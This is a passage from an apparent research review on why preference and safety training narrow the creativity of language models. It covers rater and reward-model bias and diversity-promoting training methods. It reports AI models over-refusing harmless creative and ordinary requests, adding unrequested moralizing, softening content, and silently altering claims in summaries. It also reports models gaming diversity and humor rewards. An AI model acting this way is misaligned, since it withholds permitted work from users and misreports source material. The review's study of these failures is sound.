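The published abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* says typicality bias plays "a central role in mode collapse". The data support a weaker claim, that raters' choices correlate with probability and that such a preference would narrow a model if training followed it. To show a central role, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on ordinary preferences and one on preferences with typicality bias removed, and compare their diversity. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment, and their main experiments test a prompting method for recovering variety.

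### Reward models with tastes of their own

A reward model might give higher scores to familiar words even if its raters had no preference for them. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common. All ten did so when "greatest" was replaced with "best", and seven did when it was replaced with "worst".

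Some of this happens because cheerful words are common in English. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suggest that the reward models may have inherited a tendency to favor common words from the base models they started as. These tests used one-word answers, which are very different from stories, but if the same thing happens with longer text, hiring more adventurous raters would only partly solve the problem.

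Two other studies support the idea of inherited taste. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever data they trained on. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models' scores for 4,800 answers with the probability that each of ten language models gave those answers. To isolate one language model's style, they subtracted the typical probability across the others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Because of the subtraction, these correlations measure a taste for particular models' styles and can't show whether reward models score typical text higher in general.

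### Experts, general readers and AI judges

Raters with different training can want opposite things from prose, though the account so far treats them as one group. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with an MFA (a graduate degree) in creative writing and three chatbots to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and below 1 means they favoured the human one.

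| AI passages | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a prompt | Better writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Chatbot with a prompt | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's books | Better writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |

The top row matters most for preference training. On the same passages, the experts strongly preferred the human writing and the general readers preferred the chatbots'. A developer who collected preferences from the general readers would reward the kind of prose the experts rejected. Once the AI was fine-tuned on one author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing, so the experts weren't simply hostile to machine writing. Clichés account for only some of the experts' earlier dislike. Among the MFA-trained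 readers, stylistic features, mainly cliché density, explained about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was as AI and how little they liked it.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied what different readers respond to. They collected 101 people's ratings of 1,471 human and AI stories from five earlier studies, measured 17 features of each story, and built a separate statistical model of each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, responded to readability and rich vocabulary. The second, mostly experts, responded more to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion. However, each of the five studies had recruited only one kind of reader, so the experts and lay readers had mostly read different stories and answered different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

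Expert taste might reverse the sign of α. Sui scored passages of fiction with a reward model trained on experts' preferences and found that less predictable continuations scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for AI writing. These correlations are tiny, and the scores came from a model, not from the experts. But the sign of α matters a great deal in the formula. If β were 0.1 and α were −0.05, γ would be 0.5, and the three jokes that started at 50%, 30% and 20% would end at 42%, 32% and 26%. In principle, preference tuning with raters who are tired of clichés would make a model more varied.

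Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of both groups, and those judges strongly favor AI writing. Tutone and colleagues gave their 200 stories to an AI judge. People had rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, but the judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities. It also tended to rate more predictable stories as more original, though predictable is close to the opposite of original. Part of that correlation may reflect its preference for AI stories, which tend to be more predictable than human ones.

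This taste doesn't seem to come from post-training making models prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr choose the better of two stories by the other family's models. No trained version favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training did make the choices depend more on length and on which story came first. All the stories were by language models, so the judges could still favour AI prose over human prose for other reasons.

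An AI judge said to "agree with humans" may agree with experts but not with crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for a set of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. The gap remained with a much larger judge, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

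### When no one's favourite wins

Averaging raters' preferences can also favour a safe answer that is no rater's first choice. Suppose five people compare a mild pun with five offbeat jokes. Each person prefers two of the offbeat jokes to the pun, but only two people prefer any given offbeat joke to it. The pun then beats every other joke by three votes to two. If the offbeat jokes do equally well against each other, the reward model scores the pun 0.41 above each of them. With β = 0.1 and all six jokes equally likely before training, the ideal solution gives the pun a 92% probability.

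A typicality test on these votes would show a clear preference for the familiar joke, provided the base model also gave the pun the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues' estimate pools everyone's choices, so it can't distinguish this pattern from a bias in each rater. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) links the loss of diversity to both typicality bias and differences between raters, and reports that these effects persist however large the dataset grows.

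Raters disagree most about creative writing. On the quality of writing, the MFA-trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed moderately before the fine-tuning (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement), but the general readers hardly agreed (0.08). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters who have to choose will do so even when they have no real opinion, and that under time pressure they may go by superficial features. Individual whims tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a slight preference that most raters share, such as for smoother sentences, does not. To preserve offbeat jokes, a developer would have to record which rater preferred which response, but most preference datasets record only a single winner for each pair.

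## What refusal and safety training add

Raters' preferences can push a model towards familiar answers even when harm isn't a concern. Safety training, which aims to prevent harm, could further reduce originality in three ways. A model might refuse a creative request, or comply but soften the content, for instance by giving a murderer in a story a guilty conscience. Learning to be careful might also make it more repetitive on requests that have nothing to do with harm.

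Refusing and softening should mostly affect dark or offensive material. They can't explain why aligned models keep picking the same random number or comparing time to a river, because a request for a random number or a metaphor about time contains nothing to refuse or soften. Most of the narrowing that researchers have measured is on harmless requests like these, so safety training could only have caused it as a side effect, and that possibility has the least evidence.

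### Refused requests

Some of the best-known complaints come from comedians. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, some of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023. The comedians tried to write material with chatbots, and most found them little help. They called the results bland, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". They also objected to the moderation. One reported that a chatbot had declined to write a monologue from the perspective of an Asian woman but had written one for a white man.

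A safety measure probably caused the refusal to write the monologue, but the bland jokes could have had many causes. The workshops didn't compare the chatbots with a base model, and chatbots have changed a lot since 2023. The complaint about the monologue still points to a real problem with crude moderation. A model that treats any mention of a minority as a risk is least useful to comedians who joke about belonging to one.

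It is unclear how often current models refuse harmless creative requests, but there are figures for harmless requests in general. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *HumorReject* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used it to test two chat models before and after several kinds of extra safety training. The table shows how often each version complied.

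| Version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| With Circuit Breaker | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| With HumorReject | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| With DeRTa | 72.4% | 25.6% |
| With DeepAug | 60.4% | 38.0% |

Two of the four methods made the models refuse many more harmless requests, and the other two made little difference. The choice of data matters too. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding contrastive prompts, harmless requests that resemble those a model should decline, helped prevent unnecessary refusals. Refusing harmless requests is therefore partly a flaw in particular training recipes, not an unavoidable result of making models safe.

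Some developers' published rules also treat needless refusal as a flaw. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists refusing to engage with fiction as a failure of over-caution, along with moralizing when nobody asked. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the value of creative work against possible harm, for example when someone asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec generally ruled out erotica and extreme gore but made an exception for creative and other contexts where such content is appropriate. Under either set of rules, a dark theme alone is no reason to refuse a story. But these documents describe intended behavior, and a trained model may behave differently.

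Writers don't always mind being refused. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted to refusals of harmless writing requests. Whether a refusal could prompt useful reflection depended on what the writer believed makes writing good, how far along the work was and what role the writer wanted the AI to play. A refusal might help a writer who is better off finishing a scene alone, but that writer can also choose to work alone without being refused.

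### Villains in fiction

A model can also accept a request and write something milder than the user wanted. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in how models play fictional villains. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from works of fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, with Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* at the top level and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic young king of *Game of Thrones*, at the bottom. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and asked it to continue the scene in character.

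An AI judge then listed the moments when a character acted out of character and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the total severity of the lapses, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The table shows the average across all the models and how common each kind of character was in the larger collection from which the 800 came.

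| Moral level | Share of the full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The decline is clear and appeared whether the prompt used the first or third person. The rarity of villains in fiction can't fully explain it, since egoists were more common than paragons in the collection and still scored much lower.

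But the pattern doesn't fit the safety explanation very well. Most of the decline is between flawed heroes and egoists (0.43 of 0.59 points), and very little is between egoists and villains (0.09). If models avoided depicting harm, one would expect a large drop at villains, who set out to hurt people. Yi and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes selfishness hard for them to imitate. That is plausible, but the decline would then come from helpfulness training as much as from safety training.

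The results for individual traits are also mixed. Characters with negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41) than those with positive ones (3.16). Yet the average was higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33) or manipulative villains (3.39). The models did well with Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting* (1.29), and badly with John Beecham, the paranoid and withdrawn murderer in *The Alienist* (3.88). Both men are violent, so violence alone can't be what makes a character hard for the models.

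Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalizes deceptive language more than plain aggression, which may make subtlety harder for models. In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults, threaten each other and start shoving. Claude's version was clumsier and more violent than it should have been, but inexperienced human writers often make the same mistake, so safety training may not be the cause.

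Yi and colleagues didn't give the same scenes to base models, so their results can't show whether post-training is responsible. Schemers may be harder to write than heroes, in which case base models would show the same decline. They also report that models with strong safety training did especially badly, citing Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains. But they had no measure of how much safety training each model had received, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower.

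The scoring also casts some doubt on this result. Each extra turn adds 0.15 points, so a villain who speaks three fewer times than a hero loses 0.45 points, about as much as the whole drop from flawed heroes to egoists. But shorter dialogue also leaves less room for mistakes, so speaking less could raise or lower a villain's score overall. No people checked whether the villains that the AI judge marked down were worse to read.

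### Softer words and unwanted morals

In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to help with 24 pieces of writing, combining four literary forms with six topics, and checked its replies for softening and other bad habits. The model toned down the language or emotion in 5 of the 24 sessions (20.8%) and added moral commentary that nobody had requested in 6 (25%). In one test, the researchers told the model that the hero should realize that lying was the only way to save the day.

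The model moralized in 5 of 12 sessions on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, but in only 1 of 12 on serial killers, narcissists and viruses. If safety training caused the moralizing, we would expect more of it on the dangerous subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that the model wrote more briefly about sensitive topics, which left less room to moralize. The difference could also be luck, since with so few sessions a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. They describe such habits as frequent by-products of safety training, but they tested only one finished model and had nothing to compare it with.

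*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested softening more rigorously, using summaries instead of stories. The documents in each of its 940 pairs differed only in their central claim, which the model was likely to accept in one and reject in the other. A faithful summary would report either claim as written, but models often changed the ones they rejected, sometimes by turning "confirmed" into "claims" and sometimes by reversing the meaning without telling the reader. The gap in faithfulness is the share of faithful summaries for acceptable claims minus the share for unacceptable ones.

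Zahraei and colleagues then retrained Llama-3.1-8B with the Tulu 3 recipe, once with all the data and once without the safety data. Studies of creative writing lack this kind of comparison.

| Training | Gap with safety data | Gap without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.7 points | 8.7 points |
| After SFT and DPO | 21.8 points | 20.2 points |

Removing the safety data made summaries of safety-related documents more faithful, by 2.2 percentage points after SFT and 7.5 after DPO, so safety data can cause a model to alter what it is given. But about nine-tenths of the overall gap remained at both stages without the safety data. That comparison somewhat understates the effect of the safety data, because removing it also made summaries of other factual documents slightly less faithful.

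The rest of the gap may come partly from training for truthfulness. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. A judge scoring truthfulness could easily mark down a summary that accurately repeats a false claim. Zahraei and colleagues also scored their documents with a Tulu 3 reward model, which scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion but only 78.6% on safety topics.

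In fiction, the same tendency could lead a model to correct a character who is supposed to be wrong. That would be a serious fault in a novelist's assistant, because novels are full of characters who lie or believe false things. But Zahraei and colleagues tested documents written in the style of research institutions, and a model may treat a character's opinions differently. When they used real social media posts about health, the models almost never reversed a claim, though they still often hedged it.

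### Whether a joke needs to be harmful

One worry is that safety training removes what makes jokes funny. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested the link between humour and harm in six open models in *Engagement Undermines Safety*. They took 10,000 joke setups from Reddit and had the models write several punchlines for each. A scorer trained on Reddit votes rated how funny the jokes were, and a language model labelled each one for humour, stereotypes and toxicity.

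Jokes with stereotypes or toxic content scored higher for humour. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 10 to 21% of the mean humour score, but that range appears to reflect the models with the largest effects. The average gain across all six models was about 6 or 7%. The language model's humour labels correlated weakly with its stereotype labels (0.10) and with toxicity (0.21).

These figures reflect ratings from automatic scorers. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the scorer trained on Reddit votes may have learned that community's preference for stereotypes. They also took their setups from jokes with stereotyped punchlines, which made it unusually easy for the models to write another one. About 55% of the punchlines contained stereotypes, but the share would probably be lower for ordinary joke requests.

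People judged only a smaller set of satirical headlines written by three models. The percentages in the paper imply the following counts.

| Model | Funny headlines with a stereotype | Unfunny headlines with a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 | 6 of 38 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 | 5 of 55 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8 of 34 | 10 of 65 |
| All three | 25 of 117 (21%) | 21 of 158 (13%) |

The funny headlines contained stereotypes more often, but a difference of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. More importantly, 92 of the 117 funny headlines had no stereotype at all. (The toxicity labels for headlines are no help here. The language model that assigned them also called more than 80% of the original, serious headlines toxic.)

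Harmless jokes can still be funny, even if harmful ones have a small advantage. In the main experiment, the language model gave its top humour label to 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes and 68.7% of jokes without stereotypes. It gave this label freely, so the high percentages don't show that most of the jokes were funny, but the ratings of the two groups clearly overlap.

The loss in quality from filtering jokes depends on how many developers remove and how much better those are than the rest. Suppose harmless jokes score 100 on average, stereotyped ones score 107, and a model writes equal numbers of each. Removing every stereotyped joke lowers the average from 103.5 to 100, or about 3%. A developer could make up for this by generating more jokes and keeping the best harmless ones. The loss is larger if the filter also rejects jokes that mention a group without insulting it, as in the comedian's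 complaint about the monologue.

The result is a stronger warning about training a model only to be funny. If the scorer that supplies the reward rates stereotyped jokes slightly higher, the model can raise its score by using more stereotypes. Asking for the style of a famous comedian also raised the share of stereotyped jokes, from 54.9 to 59.1% by one classifier. Telling the models not to be offensive only partly reduced the share, from 61 to 52% with OLMo-2-13B and from 61 to 44% with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

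The lower scores in the CleanComedy project are some evidence that the material used to make a model safer could still make it less funny. But filtering a collection changes its size and subject matter as well as its offensiveness, and a model trained on a small set of mild puns will probably write similar jokes.

### Declining with a joke

HumorReject, one of the methods in the XSTest comparison, shows that a safe reply can be a joke instead of a stock apology. Wu and colleagues trained the chat models on 400 pairs of replies. For each of 200 harmful requests, the preferred reply was a harmless joke written by GPT-4o, and the rejected one was a harmful answer. For example, when the request was for a podcast episode spreading false information about a deadly disease, the preferred reply suggested an episode on "Spontaneous Chicken Dance Syndrome", in which people burst into dance whenever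 they hear the word "broccoli".

Wu and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 new harmful requests. An AI judge decided whether each reply was safe, humorous or a direct refusal.

| Version | Safe | Humorous | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| After HumorReject | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The model became no less safe on these requests, and almost all of its stock refusals disappeared. This is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to produce one bland kind of reply.

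It doesn't show that the model became funnier or more original. The judge decided only whether a reply was humorous, not whether anyone would laugh. The published examples also resemble one another. Besides the chicken dance, they include a pet unicorn that moonwalks and a "Laughing Powder" made of one part tickle and two parts giggle. A model that learned its jokes from GPT-4o might replace a stock refusal with jokes that are all whimsical in the same way. Wu and colleagues don't report how varied the replies were.

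The other half of the training data paired 200 ordinary requests with a plain reply, which was preferred, and a joke by GPT-4o, which was rejected. This was meant to stop the model from joking when people want a straight answer, such as to a question about tax, but it could also make the model less funny when a little humour would be welcome. Wu and colleagues found little change in general knowledge or willingness to help with harmless requests, but they did not test creative writing.

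Joking is also the wrong response to some requests. Someone who asks about suicide may need help, and a joke could be cruel. A better lesson from HumorReject is that developers can choose what form a safe reply takes. They could train a model to offer a different scene, discuss the theme or decline in plain language, depending on the request.

### Removing only the safety data

None of this settles whether safety training makes harmless answers less original. As with Mohammadi's claim about debiasing, settling it would require comparing stories and jokes from two copies of a model that differ only in their safety data. The Tulu 3 developers trained such copies but did not compare their stories and jokes. They removed the safety examples from the SFT data for their 8-billion-parameter model and, in a separate run, removed the examples from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations.

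| SFT data | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.4 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 12.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat | 7.5 | 70.1 | 95.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality by having a language model compare a chatbot's answers with those of another model. Removing the safety data left the AlpacaEval 2 score unchanged but lowered the safety score by more than 18 points. Removing WildChat lowered chat quality substantially. The developers conclude that safety data are largely independent of the model's other skills.

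This result makes it less likely that safety data spoil ordinary answers, but it is weak evidence about originality. The test scores only one answer per prompt, so a model that gives everyone the same good answer does as well as one that varies its answers. The test also includes few requests for fiction, and the AI judge may favor chatbot prose, as other AI judges do. The result covers only the SFT stage, and preference tuning often narrows the output further.

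Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring creative output in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*. They mainly wanted to know whether making a chat model less eager to agree with users would improve its writing. For comparison, they also trained two models to be less likely to give cautious, safety-minded replies. They tested stories in two ways and used the Divergent Association Task, in which the model lists ten unrelated nouns.

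| Model and training | Story score from an AI judge | Stories preferred to the original model's | Divergent Association Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 40.2 | – | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, less cautious | 41.1 | 57% | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, less sycophantic | 42.0 | 88% | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.1 | – | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less cautious | 18.0 | 29% | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less sycophantic | 34.2 | 70% | 73.2 |

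Reducing caution improved Llama slightly on all three measures but made Qwen's stories much worse. If caution were holding back these models' creativity, both should have improved. Qwen's drop doesn't show that caution is good for fiction, because this kind of training can damage a model in other ways. When Ling and colleagues trained the models away from their ordinary helpful replies, the story scores also fell sharply. Changing a finished model is therefore a poor substitute for leaving the safety data out from the start.

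The larger gains from reducing sycophancy suggest that it may matter more than caution. A writing partner that agrees with everything will rarely propose a surprising turn. However, the story preferences came from a small model trained on Reddit votes, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that less sycophancy caused the better writing.

Two findings also cast doubt on safety training as the main cause of narrowing on harmless requests. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward unrelated to safety and still got a model to give the same number almost every time. Safety prompts made up only about 4% of the SFT examples for Olmo 3 Think 7B, whose stories lost most of their variety at that stage. But a small share can have a noticeable effect, as Fortier and colleagues found when they planted the sandwich metaphor. If refusals and careful replies all have the same polite, measured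 tone, a model might carry that tone into its stories.

The main gap in the evidence is that no published experiment seems to have added or removed only the safety data and then measured how diverse, original or funny the model's writing was. Rios-Sialer also says that too few studies have asked how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous. Zahraei and colleagues have already tested a version of Tulu 3 8B trained without safety data alongside the standard SFT version, so researchers could now ask both for the same stories and jokes. They would need harmless prompts as well as dark ones, several answers to each, and human readers who don't know which model wrote what. To cover preference tuning too, they would have to repeat the comparison after DPO, where Zahraei and colleagues found the larger effect on summaries.

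## Training methods that reward originality

Ordinary preference tuning scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving every user the same good answer. Developers can change this by choosing different training pairs, giving some pairs more weight, or rewarding variety directly. In published tests, these changes usually make answers more varied but often lower their quality somewhat. Their effect on safety is mostly unknown.

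### Choosing rare winners

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good pool, and answers near the bottom form a poor one. A setting, ρ, determines how far each pool extends.
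3. The rarest answer in the good pool becomes the preferred answer.
4. The most common answer in the poor pool becomes the rejected answer.

DivPO can measure rarity by an answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are or by a judge model's rating. Suppose metaphors about time have scores from 0 to 10, and ρ is 30%, so the preferred answer must score at least 7. Ordinary selection would choose a comparison to a river that scored 10. DivPO would choose a comparison to a loom that scored 7.5 if it was the rarest answer above the threshold. Rejecting common answers should also reduce DPO's squeezing effect, which is worst when the rejected answer was already rare.

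One test asked models for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of different values as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. The trained versions learned from answers they generated during training.

| Model | Different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
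| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama after DPO | 8.5% | 100% |
| Llama after DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6% increase in persona diversity reported for DivPO in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's.

The gains were smaller for stories. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to list five keywords for a story title, then had the original Llama write a paragraph from each list. With ρ at 10%, the stories contained 4% more distinct words than those based on DPO's keywords, and their reward score was almost the same. With ρ at 50%, they contained 30% more, but the score was 7% lower. These word counts don't show whether the plots also varied more.

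### Giving rare winners more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) kept the existing pairs and multiplied each one's DPO loss by a weight. The weight is based on the average embedding distance between the preferred answer and the other answers to the same prompt, rescaled so that each prompt's smallest weight is 0 and its average is 1. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, subtracting the smallest and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair whose preferred story is the most unusual then counts four times as much as a pair whose preferred story is either of the middle two. A pair whose preferred story is the most typical doesn't count at all. The weight never changes which story is preferred, so an unusual story that readers disliked gains nothing.

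The training data were stories that Reddit users had written in response to shared prompts, and stories with more upvotes were treated as better. The best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, wrote stories that were nearly as diverse in meaning as the human ones and scored about as well as GPT-4o's on a reward model trained on upvotes. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* summarizes the results as 23% more diversity with a 5% loss of quality.

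Five of the researchers also compared sets of four summarized stories without knowing which model had written them.

| Weighted model compared with | More diverse set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same stories | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The lower row is the fairer test of the weighting, and its difference in quality could be due to chance. The evaluators also barely agreed on which set in that row was more diverse (alpha = 0.12). Ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories already produced more variety than GPT-4o, so much of the advantage over GPT-4o probably came from training on many human answers to each prompt.

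Some of the variety may also have come from ignoring the prompt. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", the weighted model wrote about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, which fits the line, and about a child who meets spirits while diving, which is original but has no obvious connection to it.

The method needs several answers per prompt. Quality fell when there were at most four answers per prompt, perhaps because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed the drop in quality but lost some of the added diversity. In the same experiments, DivPO produced less diverse answers than the weighted method, but they usually scored slightly higher for quality.

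Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to four qualities:

weight = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

CrPO trains a model using measures of an answer's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. It measures diversity with the same distance that Chung and colleagues used. Novelty depends on how far apart in meaning the answer's words are, compared with other answers to the prompt. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. The training data were 42,058 pairs of human-rated answers to psychological tests of creativity.

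Each of the first three weights raised its own measure the most, but this result is partly circular because the evaluation used the same formulas as the training. The human test is better evidence, although it used only four prompts. In 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions, people judged the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than GPT-4o and the other baselines.

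In a later comparison, *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) reported that CrPO raised the Vendi score of Llama-3.1-8B's stories from 2.91 to 3.85. But an AI judge's rating of how well the stories fitted the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of 5.

### Rewarding variety in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can compare a model's answers as it writes them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did this at Meta with a method named DARLING. A classifier sorts the answers to each prompt into groups with the same meaning, and each answer then earns:

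reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes. Three are versions of the same joke and have a quality of 0.8, while the fourth is different and has a quality of 0.6. If the reward is quality alone, the average reward is 0.75, so training makes the repeated joke more likely. DARLING multiplies the quality of each repeated joke by ⅓, which gives a reward of 0.27, and multiplies the quality of the different joke by 1, which leaves it at 0.6. The average reward is now 0.35, so training makes the different joke more likely.

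The bonus shrinks as the rare joke becomes common. With only two jokes, many samples and no KL penalty, the two jokes earn equal rewards when the model tells each in proportion to its quality, here 57% and 43% of the time. Under ordinary reward maximization, the model would end up telling only the better joke.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat requests, with and without the diversity factor. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench and an AI judge's rating of creative writing.

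| Model | Distinct answers | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 5.28 | 636 |
| Llama 8B, quality reward | 2.08 | 659 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 70B, original | 2.95 | 737 |
| Llama 70B, quality reward | 2.31 | 1261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 1531 |

DARLING improved both variety and quality, so the two don't always conflict. However, its classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so the test closely resembles the reward. The result for the 8B model also depended on omitting a step in standard GRPO, which divides each training signal by the spread of rewards in the group and so magnifies tiny differences between answers. With that step included, DARLING reached only 3.35 distinct answers.

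Cruder measures of diversity are easier for a model to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in answers to mathematics problems, the model sometimes switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* instead rewards a group of answers using the determinant of a table of their similarities, which is close to zero if any two answers are nearly identical.

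Even a measure of meaning can miss similarities between stories. For example, a model may vary the characters and setting while every story moves from grief to hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that variety in both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding a creative answer makes it more common and therefore less creative. They left the answering model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged and trained a separate model to write short guidance for each prompt. They rewarded the guidance when the resulting answers were good, varied and unlike a reference set of answers. The comparison with the reference set matters for originality because varied answers can all stay close to familiar ideas.

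With the guidance, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers per prompt were novel, good and distinct, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly, one of them DARLING. The guidance also raised the number of distinct answers from four commercial models by a factor of 4.5 to 10. These automatic measures show whether an answer is new for the model, not whether it is new to readers.

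Other researchers have used reinforcement learning mainly to improve writing quality. *RLMR (2025)* combines a reward model for literary quality with a check that the text follows instructions, and adjusts the balance between them during training. *RISE-RL (2026)* reports that an ordinary reward based on a list of criteria made Qwen3-4B's creative writing less coherent and worse in style, while the paper's own variant improved every quality measure and raised diversity by 5.8%. Some reward for writing seems necessary to improve stories, since RL-Zero had none and its stories stayed varied but did not get better.

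### Separating entropy from the reference model

The KL penalty in RLHF does two things at once. It encourages the model to spread its probability, and it favours answers that the reference model was likely to give. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave these two effects separate weights:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) + λ H(π) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

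H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, measured with natural logarithms. The weight λ sets how much entropy counts, and β sets how much staying close to the reference model counts. If λ equals β, this is the ordinary RLHF objective.

Adding a little probability to an answer changes J at a rate of R(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − λ ln π(y) − λ. At the best solution, this rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Solving for π(y) gives:

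π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) × exp(R(y)/λ)

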